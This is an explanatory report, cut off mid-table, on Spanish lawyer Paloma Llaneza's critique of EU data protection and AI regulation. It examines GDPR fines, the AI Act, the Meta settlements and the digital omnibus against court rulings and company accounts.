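# Paloma Llaneza on EU regulation of AI and data protection

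## Who Paloma Llaneza is and which laws are at issue

Paloma Llaneza is a Spanish lawyer and systems auditor who writes about how the European Union regulates personal data and artificial intelligence. Llaneza argues that EU law aims to put people at the centre of technology but does little to change the conduct of the largest companies, which operate from outside the Union and treat fines as one more cost. Llaneza adds that such rules work only once technical standards supply the details, and that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, misses the generative AI that consumers use. Llaneza made most of these points in a few paragraphs in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), a page of expert comments for journalists on the political deal behind the Act.

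### Career and professional interests

Planeta's publisher biography, *Paloma Llaneza*, describes more than 25 years of advising businesses on technology, the internet and IT security. The biographical note to Llaneza's *Datanomics* (2019) adds university teaching, regular contributions to the newspaper *El País*, and work as an editor of technical standards for ISO, the worldwide standards organisation, and for the European bodies CEN and ETSI. The standards work is relevant to Llaneza's views on regulation because much EU product law, including the AI Act, states its requirements in general terms and leaves committees of engineers to write specifications that companies can build to.

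They are also chief executive of Razona Legaltech, which Science Media Centre Spain's *Paloma Llaneza* describes as a technology consultancy specialising in digital identity. EU law shapes that market by obliging every member state to offer its residents a European Digital Identity Wallet (EUDI Wallet), an app for proving identity or a single fact such as age. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban children under 16* (2026), Llaneza proposed the wallet as a way to check ages without exposing identities, and said that "many of us have been working on" it for a long time.

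Llaneza therefore has a professional interest in these issues, most directly in age checks, because a system built on the wallet would presumably raise demand for what Razona sells. The interest in fines is less direct, though a compliance adviser has little reason to want laws that clients can ignore. Llaneza declared no conflicts of interest for the 2023 comment on the AI Act. Science Media Centre Spain recorded no reply to its request for a declaration for the 2026 comment on age checks.

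### The published statements

Llaneza has set out these views in one book and in several much shorter pieces, all of the latter for Science Media Centre Spain.

| Date | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2019 | Book | *Datanomics*, on the trade in personal data |
| Undated, probably 2023 or earlier | Opinion article | "Victims of artificial intelligence", on synthetic pornography |
| 9 December 2023 | Short comment to journalists | The political agreement on the AI Act |
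| 3 February 2026 | Short comment to journalists | Spain's plan to bar under-16s from social media |
| 2026 | Short comment to journalists | A study questioning the evidence for such bans |
| Late August 2026 | Opinion article | Meta's settlement with US states over harm to teenagers |

Two of the dates are inferred. The article on synthetic pornography is last on Llaneza's profile page, below the comment of December 2023, and the other items run from newest to oldest. Science Media Centre Spain's *With Meta’s deal, the ones who stand to gain are the lawyers* refers to a settlement reached "this week", and *Will Meta’s mega-settlement change social media?*, from the University of Georgia's Terry College of Business, dates that settlement to 26 August 2026.

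These texts can't all be given the same weight. The Meta article makes a detailed argument with figures, but it is about American litigation, so it applies to European fines only by analogy. The comment on the AI Act is about the law itself, but it consists of brief answers to four set questions, published at 7.15 on the morning after negotiators reached the deal. There was no final text yet, and Radel-Cormann (2024), in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, noted that technical discussions were still going on to finish it. Llaneza was judging the political agreement as the institutions had announced it, so some of the comments may fit the published regulation less well, or better.

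### The argument of *Datanomics*

*Datanomics* is a book of about 300 pages for general readers on how companies collect personal data and make money from it. Llaneza starts by explaining that for decades programmers designed systems to produce only the data a task required, because computing power was scarce. That restraint disappeared when processing became cheap, and people now give away hundreds of pieces of data without being aware of it.

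Many of these data come from things that people don't usually think of as recording devices. Deusto, the publisher of *Datanomics* (2019), introduces the book by asking whether a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) or a car left open is more dangerous, then mentions fitness bands, Instagram accounts and the location trail left by a mobile phone. Llaneza deals with data that people hand over knowingly, data they leave without noticing, and data that companies infer from the rest.

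Inference links data from a fitness band to decisions at a bank. A company pools one person's records with those of millions of others and builds a model that predicts how people with similar records will behave. Google and Facebook use such models to sell advertising, and Llaneza points out that police forces and financial firms use similar predictions. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour, finances or other traits. It helps explain why a lender might refuse credit to someone who has never failed to pay a debt, which is another of Deusto's questions. A scoring model rates applicants partly by their resemblance to other people, some of whom have defaulted.

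Llaneza doubts that such processing is neutral. People with biases write the programs, and the programs learn from language and behaviour that are also biased. Users do part of the training whenever they fill in a questionnaire, write a paragraph or identify an image. Outsiders can't inspect the result because the companies keep their algorithms as trade secrets. Llaneza gives Google's search models as an example. Llaneza also thinks competition law doesn't help much. Competition authorities check whether a dominant company raises prices for consumers, but Google and Facebook don't charge their users money. They collect data from them instead, which the usual test doesn't count. Meanwhile, the dominant companies buy smaller ones that might have offered something different.

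People put up with it partly because the service appears to be free, which makes the exchange hard to see. They also tend to think privacy concerns only what they choose to publish, and overlook what they give away in everything else they do online. The publisher, Deusto, gives the example of a person who feels intimidated when the police ask for identification in the street but doesn't worry at all about the location record on their phone. Llaneza also blames the belief, held with "religious fervor" in Deusto's English wording, that data are the solution and never the problem.

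The book came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and its targets are profiling and advertising. It supports Llaneza's later statements about personal data much better than those about chatbots. It was published nine months after the EU began to apply its main data protection law, and the synopsis addresses a reader who has spent months accepting new privacy policies "without bothering to read a single one". Companies had rewritten many of those policies because of that law.

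### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or RGPD in Spanish) dates from April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly any use of information about an identifiable person. It also applies to companies outside the EU that collect or process Europeans' data, as apd.cat's *The RGPD turns 10 years old* (2026) notes.

The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of six lawful bases. The best known is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The other five are performing a contract with the person, meeting a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, carrying out a public task, and pursuing the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. A company can therefore often process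 data lawfully without asking for consent, provided it can defend its choice of basis afterwards.

The law can require a company to inform people, and it can void consent that the company obtained improperly. But the consent rule is limited because the law can't make people read the policies they accept.

The definition of personal data is disputed. *Newsletter Economía del Dato* (2025), from the Spanish law firm Garrigues, describes a company that replaces names with codes and passes the coded records to a second company. The first company can still match the codes to people, so the records remain personal data for it and it needs a lawful basis. They may not be personal data for the second company if it has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This distinction matters a good deal in a trade that depends on passing records between companies.

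Article 22 of the GDPR covers the refused loan. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. For years lenders and credit agencies could each say the other was responsible, since the agency only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed most of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing the score already counts as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The court left a German court to decide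 whether national law provided a valid exception.

National authorities enforce these laws, and the main one in Spain is the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD). When a company operates in several member states, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many of the large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026) from ISMS Forum, a Spanish association of information security professionals, shows that Spain leads Europe in the number of sanctions, while the value of the fines is concentrated in Ireland and Luxembourg. The lead-authority rule is one reason for this pattern. ISMS Forum cautions that Spain also publishes more of its sanctions than other countries do.

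An authority can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious infringements. The maximum for lesser ones is half that.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Unlike the GDPR, which focuses on the people whose data companies use, the AI Act focuses on products. It resembles the EU's rules for machinery or medical devices, but also requires that products not endanger fundamental rights.

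The first recital shows that mixture, giving the law's purpose as improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, and protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. CSIC's *The AI Act and Ethics Screening in Horizon 2* (2024), a presentation from Spain's national research council, quotes the passage under the remark "Too many objectives!" The law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024) complained that the Act's measures of control "far outweigh the promotion measures". Llaneza instead doubts how much control the law will achieve.

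The Act sets duties according to risk. *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025), an article in the Spanish law journal *Derecom*, stresses that these duties apply to organisations that use AI systems as well as to developers. The Act prohibits the highest-risk practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, exploiting people's vulnerabilities to distort what they do, and, with exceptions for the police, identifying people by their faces in public in real time. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to prohibit two more practices after a Spanish proposal against sexual deepfakes, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), an announcement from the Spanish government.

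Most of the Act's text applies to high-risk systems, the category below prohibited ones. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* lists examples, including certain systems used in water and electricity networks, medical devices, recruitment, access to education, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use good-quality data, log the systems' activity, document how they work, and make human oversight possible. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness also count as high-risk, so the refused loan falls under both laws. The GDPR gives the applicant rights against the decision, and the AI Act governs how the provider builds and tests the system that made it.

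A third group of systems is subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must, with some exceptions, disclose that it is one. The Act leaves all other systems, such as spam filters, largely unregulated, apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

This scheme classifies systems by what people use them for, which works badly for a model that can do almost anything. The Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which people in the 2023 debate usually called foundation models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic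 risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft or tampering. A code of practice explains what these duties involve in practice. The European AI Office, a part of the Commission, coordinated its drafting with close to 1,000 participants, according to Garrigues' *Newsletter Economía del Dato, Privacidad y Ciberseguridad* (2025).

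National authorities, including Spain's new Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), supervise most of the Act, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The highest fines, for prohibited practices, reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported the same maximum at the time of the December 2023 deal. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3%, and giving false information to the authorities carries fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1%. The higher amount applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which generally face the lower one.

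For a company with a worldwide turnover of 100 billion euros, the maximum fine is 7 billion euros for a prohibited practice under the AI Act and 4 billion for a serious breach of the GDPR. If the company neglects its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind consumer chatbots, the maximum under the AI Act is 3 billion, which is lower than the GDPR maximum.

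## Why Llaneza thinks fines do not change what companies do with data

Llaneza doubts that even a maximum fine of several billion euros is large enough to make every company obey the law. Llaneza gave the reasons in the December 2023 comment for Science Media Centre Spain, in a passage about EU digital law in general. Besides the GDPR, Llaneza names the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the largest ones.

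### The argument step by step

Llaneza says the EU wants to be a "moral reference for technology" but forgets how hard it is to regulate and sanction companies that operate from outside its territory. These companies include possible sanctions in their operational risk analysis, an estimate of what could go wrong and what it would cost, and decide which sanctions are worth incurring. Users are a weak check on these companies because they are "quite lost when it comes to personal and specific infringements". Llaneza doesn't elaborate, but someone who suspects a company of misusing their data has to find out which law applies and which authority is responsible, often over a small loss.

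Economists usually describe this kind of reasoning with a simple condition. A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

probability of a sanction × size of the sanction > gain from the infringement.

Llaneza does not use this formula, which is included here to explain the argument. The company in the earlier example risks a GDPR fine of at most 4 billion euros. If it puts the chance of the maximum fine at one in four, the expected cost is 1 billion, and any infringement that earns more than that is profitable. Delay also helps the company, because a practice that brings in 500 million euros a year has earned 2.5 billion by the time an authority reaches a decision five years later. The GDPR tells authorities to consider the profit from an infringement when they set a fine, but they can't exceed the cap.

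Llaneza gave no example of a company that had made this calculation. The simple version of the calculation also leaves out bad publicity, claims for damages and, above all, orders to stop using the data. Such an order can work even when the fine is small, because it ends the company's gain.

Llaneza proposes instead that Europe encourage competitive tools of its own that meet European standards. Until it does, they said, Europe will be "a colony of the US", and the US will end up sweeping European regulation away or absorbing it as "just another cost". This is plausible because a European supplier has its managers, assets and main market within reach of the authorities, which makes a sanction more likely and more damaging. But Llaneza did not explain how Europe would produce such tools, and European companies can also weigh fines against profits.

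### The Meta settlement

Llaneza returned to the subject, this time with figures, in the August 2026 article for Science Media Centre Spain on Meta's settlement with dozens of US states. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young users hooked, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars and to restrict teenagers' use of the apps. It guaranteed about 12.7 billion dollars over ten years and owes the rest only if rivals adopt similar restrictions and make comparable payments.

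Llaneza puts the guaranteed sum at between 12.1 and 12.7 billion dollars. The range is correct because the parties published different totals. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, found 12.1 billion in the District of Columbia's announcement, 12.19 billion in Connecticut's, and 12.7 billion in California's and Meta's.

The article compares these sums with Meta's finances. Most of the comparisons hold up against the 2025 accounts that Meta (2026) published in January.

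| Comparison (millions of dollars) | Llaneza | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed total of 12,100 against 2025 net profit of 60,458 | 18% | 20% |
| Annual payment of 1,270 against 2025 net profit | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Annual payment in days of 2025 profit | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Annual payment against 2025 free cash flow of 43,585 | 2.75% | 2.9% |
| Annual payment against planned 2026 capital spending of 130,000 to 145,000 | under 1% | 0.9% to 1% |

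The 18% is a slip. The free cash flow figures probably differ because Meta deducts repayments on finance leases, and without that deduction the result is exactly 2.75%. Llaneza describes the last item as investment in AI infrastructure, but the table's range covers all of Meta's capital spending.

Llaneza also points out that paying over ten years makes the settlement cheaper, because of inflation and because Meta keeps the money in the meantime. Meta's later accounts support this. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that the company booked a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, well below the full $12.7 billion. Discounting ten equal payments at just under 5% a year gives about the amount of the charge.

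The charge cut the quarter's operating profit to 12.99 billion dollars from what would have been 22.88 billion. Advertising revenue that quarter was 63.06 billion, up 26%, so the charge equaled about two weeks of advertising sales.

These comparisons show that Meta can easily afford the settlement, but not that breaking the law was profitable. Showing that would require knowing how much Meta earned from the practices the states complained about, which Llaneza does not estimate. Teenagers are only some of Meta's users, so a payment worth 2.1% of the whole company's profit could be a large share of what it makes from them.

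Llaneza is as critical of the restrictions as of the money. Parents can lift the two-hour daily limit, so if children remain hooked, Meta can blame the family. The limit and the night-time block last only five years, while most of the other terms last ten, and Llaneza infers that these two restrictions hurt Meta most. The shorter period may also have been a bargaining position, because Meta (2026) said when it announced the agreement that it would keep both for ten years, in a stricter form, if its rivals signed up.

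*Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) took a view close to Llaneza's, but James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called Meta's decision to settle "proof that the prospect of paying real money works", in a statement reproduced in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Steyer has a point. Meta agreed to change its products when faced with damages that it had warned could exceed 1.4 trillion dollars, as Gioino noted. Even a 1% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of 14 billion dollars.

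A New Mexico court has since ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, 25 billion dollars in civil penalties, in a separate privacy case, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026). That is about five months of Meta's 2025 profit and would be hard to dismiss as a routine cost if it survived an appeal. Even so, Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% after its October results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

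All of this evidence is American, so it supports a claim about the GDPR only by analogy. The states sued under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, and Meta settled mid-trial. The maximum GDPR fine, four per cent of annual revenue, would be about 8 billion dollars based on Meta's 2025 revenue, much less than the charge it booked for the settlement. The analogy may therefore understate Llaneza's case, since a company that can absorb the American payment can absorb a European fine more easily.

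### The 2019 FTC order

Llaneza expects Meta to water down the settlement, as Llaneza believes it has done before. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaching a 2012 order. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

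The FTC also imposed conditions that run until 2039. Llaneza writes that Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, appoint compliance officers the chief executive could not remove, hire an outside assessor and review every new product for privacy risks. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and every year, and risked personal liability for a false certificate.

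In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had repeatedly breached the order and had misled parents about their control over children's communications. It proposed to ban Meta from making money from minors' data. Meta responded by challenging the FTC's constitutionality, and Llaneza wrote in August 2026 that the proceedings were at a standstill. Meta's annual advertising revenue grew from 69.7 billion dollars in 2019 to 196.2 billion in 2025. Llaneza concludes that the order did not affect the data business "in the slightest".

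The revenue figures are weaker evidence than the FTC's allegations. The 2019 order regulated how Facebook managed privacy but did not prohibit targeted advertising, so revenue could have grown even if the company had complied fully. The allegations of repeated breaches are directly about compliance, but the FTC has not yet proved them.

### The remedies Llaneza thinks would work

Llaneza writes that Zuckerberg accepted the fine quickly because the FTC's proceedings carried two threats that would have changed the outcome radically. One was personal liability. By Llaneza's figures, Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes in Meta with about 14% of the capital, so the company takes no decision against the founder's wishes. A corporate fine is therefore a poor way to influence the person in charge, because other shareholders bear about 86 cents of every dollar. Llaneza sees strong indications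 that, to keep Zuckerberg from being questioned, the company paid more than its own lawyers thought reasonable. If that is right, the personal threat had more effect than the fine. Zuckerberg's control is unlikely to weaken soon, since Meta plans to issue non-voting shares in January 2027 that will preserve the existing voting structure, according to Xinhua.

The other threat was to break up the company. Starting in 2020, the FTC tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but a court ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not hold a monopoly. The FTC appealed, and Llaneza is pessimistic about the appeal.

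A third remedy, repealing Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, was beyond the FTC's powers and would have to come from Congress. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Llaneza traces the idea to a 1959 Supreme Court ruling in favour of a bookseller who could not be expected to read every book in the shop. Llaneza argues that platforms today can read everything, because they use AI to classify posts and decide who sees them. The Supreme Court declined in 2023 to settle whether the immunity covers a platform's recommendations. In a 2024 case against TikTok, a US court held that recommendations are the platform's own expression, so the immunity does not cover them. Europe can't repeal Section 230, but EU law already gives platforms a narrower exemption.

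In February 2026, Spain's government proposed making chief executives criminally liable, together with a ban on social media for under-16s. Llaneza warned that any such measure would take effect only once the executive set foot in Spain, so it might be of little use in the short term. Llaneza still found the idea very interesting, because an executive "will think twice" when their own assets are at risk, and criminal liability is more serious than civil.

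Llaneza's example was Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The timing suggests that the arrest had an effect, though this is only one case. The case also illustrates Llaneza's caveat, since the police could arrest Durov only because he had flown to France. A European arrest warrant could allow other EU countries to arrest an executive if the offence were serious enough, but one who stayed in California would be much harder to arrest.

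### GDPR fines in Spain and Ireland

The Spanish figures support Llaneza's doubts about ordinary enforcement. The Spanish data protection agency imposed 325 fines in 2025, worth 48.1 million euros in total, according to *La AEPD en 2025*, a summary of the agency's annual report by the law firm BDO Abogados. The average fine was about 148,000 euros, but it falls to about 61,000 without the eleven largest that BDO lists.

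The AEPD resolved 23,361 complaints that year, or about 72 for every fine. This suggests that fines are rare, although the ratio is not the probability of a sanction, since many complaints are unfounded and one fine can cover several. Sanction proceedings took 45% longer on average than in 2024, and preliminary investigations took 55% longer. Complaints rose by 64%, and the AEPD attributes its backlog to a lack of new inspection posts.

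The eleven fines went to companies such as the airport operator Aena, the retailer Carrefour and the energy company Repsol, and none went to a large internet platform. Most of the recipients are European, so Llaneza's European tools would not by themselves guarantee compliance. The AEPD's largest fine against an American technology company is the 10 million euros it imposed on Google in 2022, an amount Google's parent company earned in about an hour and a half. ISMS Forum lists that fine among the AEPD's ten largest.

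A large provider can move beyond the AEPD's reach, as OpenAI did. In April and May 2023 the agency received complaints alleging, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for the data it had scraped to build ChatGPT. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data. The GDPR's lead-authority rule then gave the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission, and the AEPD closed its file without ruling on the complaints. BDO Abogados expects the same to happen with other providers.

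The Irish figures fit the argument less well. By the end of 2025, Ireland had imposed 33 GDPR fines worth 4.04 billion euros, more than half the European total of 7.14 billion, according to ISMS Forum. Ireland also imposed eight of the ten largest fines in Europe, and all ten went to American companies or to TikTok, which has a Chinese parent, so European authorities can sanction companies from outside the EU.

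It is unclear how much those fines hurt the companies. Meta received five of the ten largest, worth 2.5 billion euros, or roughly 5% of its profit for 2025 alone. The largest, 1.2 billion euros in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, was little more than a quarter of the legal maximum. ISMS Forum also counts fines at the amounts the authorities announced, before any appeal or reduction. In Ireland a company has to pay only after a court confirms the fine, so an appeal can delay payment for years.

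Meta's five fines all concern conduct that began before the first fine was issued in 2022, so they don't prove that Meta ignored the earlier ones. They show how slowly the cases moved, but little about how Meta behaved after it had been fined.

### When European decisions changed a company's practice

Meta's advertising is the best test, because the dispute has run for as long as the GDPR has applied. In May 2018 Meta stopped relying on consent for personalised advertising and claimed that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The Irish authority rejected this in January 2023 and fined Meta 390 million euros. Meta then relied on its "legitimate interests", until a judgment of the EU Court of Justice and pressure from other authorities made that untenable too. In November 2023 it offered Europeans a choice between consenting and paying for a version without advertisements.

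The Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025 because that choice breached the Digital Markets Act. In January 2026 Meta told investors that it had agreed with the Commission on further changes to its option for less personalised advertisements. So European law did change what Meta does with data, but it took more than seven years. Meta's worldwide advertising revenue grew by 22% in 2025.

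On 20 November 2025 a commercial court in Madrid ordered Meta to pay 479 million euros to 87 Spanish publishers and news agencies for the same conduct. It held that Meta had gained an unfair advantage in the advertising market by using personal data without a valid legal basis between May 2018 and August 2023. The award, for Spain alone, is larger than the Irish fine for the whole EU. It is about 9% of the 5.3 billion euros the court estimated Meta earned from advertising in Spain in that period.

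Meta announced an appeal, so the judgment is better evidence of what a court can order than of what Meta will pay. It still weakens Llaneza's argument, because a company that budgets only for fines will underestimate what an infringement can cost. But Llaneza seems right about users, since the money would go to media companies that could afford a long lawsuit, and the people whose data Meta used would get none of it.

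Authorities have obtained much faster results by ordering companies to stop processing data. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In March 2024 the AEPD ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data in Spain, even though the project's lead authority was in Germany. Worldcoin challenged the order in court but suspended the scans. Both orders worked regardless of the size of any fine, because each company stood to lose the use of the data until it complied.

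## Llaneza's assessment of the AI Act

In the December 2023 comment criticising EU fines, Llaneza also assessed the AI Act. They expected it to limit profiling, but thought that it failed to address the risks of foundation models, would not work without technical standards, and regulated outdated technology rather than the generative AI that consumers use. The point about standards has held up best, while the claim about foundation models was inaccurate from the start.

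### Profiling and the SCHUFA judgment

Llaneza thought the Act would affect businesses mainly by making them limit their use of AI in decisions based on personal data, "including behavioural or emotion profiling", and analyse the risks of critical models before putting them into production. For users, Llaneza said profiling by opaque systems "should be limited", a phrase that could express a forecast or a wish.

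In support, Llaneza cited the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), issued two days earlier, but overstated it by saying it had declared the German credit scoring system "unlawful as a fully automated system in breach of the GDPR".

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so the applicant sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU court whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

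The EU court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, but the exceptions in Article 22 can still make such a decision lawful. Germany had a law on scoring that might have provided an exception. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with EU law, and the EU court left that court to decide. In a separate judgment the same day, the EU court did find a SCHUFA practice unlawful, but that judgment concerned how long the agency kept records of discharged debts.

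Llaneza's broader point about opaque systems is sounder than the summary. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case (C-203/22) in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

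The AI Act prohibits some profiling outright. Since February 2025 nobody may use AI to predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. Nor may anyone use it to infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other emotion recognition is classed as high-risk, as is credit scoring, so companies can use these systems if they meet the requirements, which include the risk analysis Llaneza expected. A provider can avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people.

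The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, however. The EU postponed them through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The part on AI became law in July 2026 and moved the start date for credit scoring to December 2027.

Many systems may escape the requirements even then. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without extra obligations, unless the design changes significantly. A bank could presumably keep using a scoring model from before the cut-off on the same terms, although it is unclear how much updating would count as a significant change.

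The omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary. This could reduce the bias that Llaneza criticised in *Datanomics*, but it would require companies to handle more sensitive data.

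Lucía Ortiz de Zárate, an AI ethics researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, commented on the deal alongside Llaneza and was more pleased with it. Ortiz de Zárate welcomed the ban on social scoring and the strict requirements for recruitment and border control, but said that time would tell whether the law was effective. The ban is in force, but the requirements for recruitment, border control and credit scoring have been postponed to December 2027. For now, a refused loan applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

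### General-purpose models

Llaneza said that the Act had not addressed the risks of foundation models, calling these models "enormous in terms of their penetration and power". Taken literally, this was wrong at the time. The introduction that Science Media Centre Spain printed above the comments lists rules for models such as ChatGPT among the main points of the deal. On the same page, Claudio Novelli, a legal researcher at the University of Bologna, praised the negotiators for choosing direct oversight of AI models over self-regulation, which France, Germany and Italy had favoured a few weeks earlier.

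The adopted text defines systemic risk in terms close to Llaneza's, as a risk from the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach, or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can therefore consider how many people use a model as well as how much computing power went into it. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

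Llaneza may have meant that the rules were too weak, which is harder to judge. Providers of new models have had duties since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing does not prove compliance, since such codes have "limited legal effect" according to the omnibus.

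The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. It can also demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawal would probably worry a large company more than a fine, for the same reason that the Italian order was effective against OpenAI.

The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI products made by the developer of the underlying model. These include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Commission also supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, such as X's chatbot, Grok. A provider can't change its supervisor by moving its European base to another country, as OpenAI did under the GDPR. National authorities still supervise most other organisations that use these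 products, such as a bank that builds a service on ChatGPT.

These powers directly address Llaneza's complaint that the EU struggles to sanction companies outside its territory. The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose periodic penalties. If national authorities ask it to act, it must tell them within four months whether it will. But the law leaves its staffing to the EU budget and says only that the Commission "should" give it enough permanent experts. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its powers against a large American company.

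Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, feared that the rules were far too strict. He thought that banks and insurers could meet them for their traditional systems, but that developers of large models would find it very difficult or impossible. The large companies' existing systems could then not operate in Europe, except through internet addresses outside it. Copyright alone would end the development of large models there, because no one can automatically check the rights in what amounts to the whole internet.

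One reason the large companies did not leave is that the final text is milder than Valencia expected. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Providers do not have to pay for each text or describe every source in the summary of training material they publish, but they must respect rights holders who opt out.

Valencia's other forecast, that the Act would shut Europe out of developing large models, is harder to test. Mistral still trains them, which counts against a complete exclusion. But Valencia also pointed out that European developers were already much smaller than American ones, so a continuing gap would not be evidence that the Act had caused it. Valencia also doubted that governments had the money or technology to provide the safe AI development environments promised in the deal. The omnibus allows the AI Office to set up an EU-wide environment of this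 kind, known as a regulatory sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. A sandbox offers legal guidance and supervised testing, which would not make up for a shortage of computing power.

### Late standards and the digital omnibus

"No regulation works anymore without technical implementation and standardisation acts," Llaneza said, adding that these details are where "the battle must be fought".

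The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer needs to know how to measure accuracy and what level is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to specify details like these. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them and publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to devise its own method and be ready to defend it. For some biometric systems, such a provider also has to have an outside body assess the system.

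In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Under the Commission's omnibus proposal, the duties would have started once standards and other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

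| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
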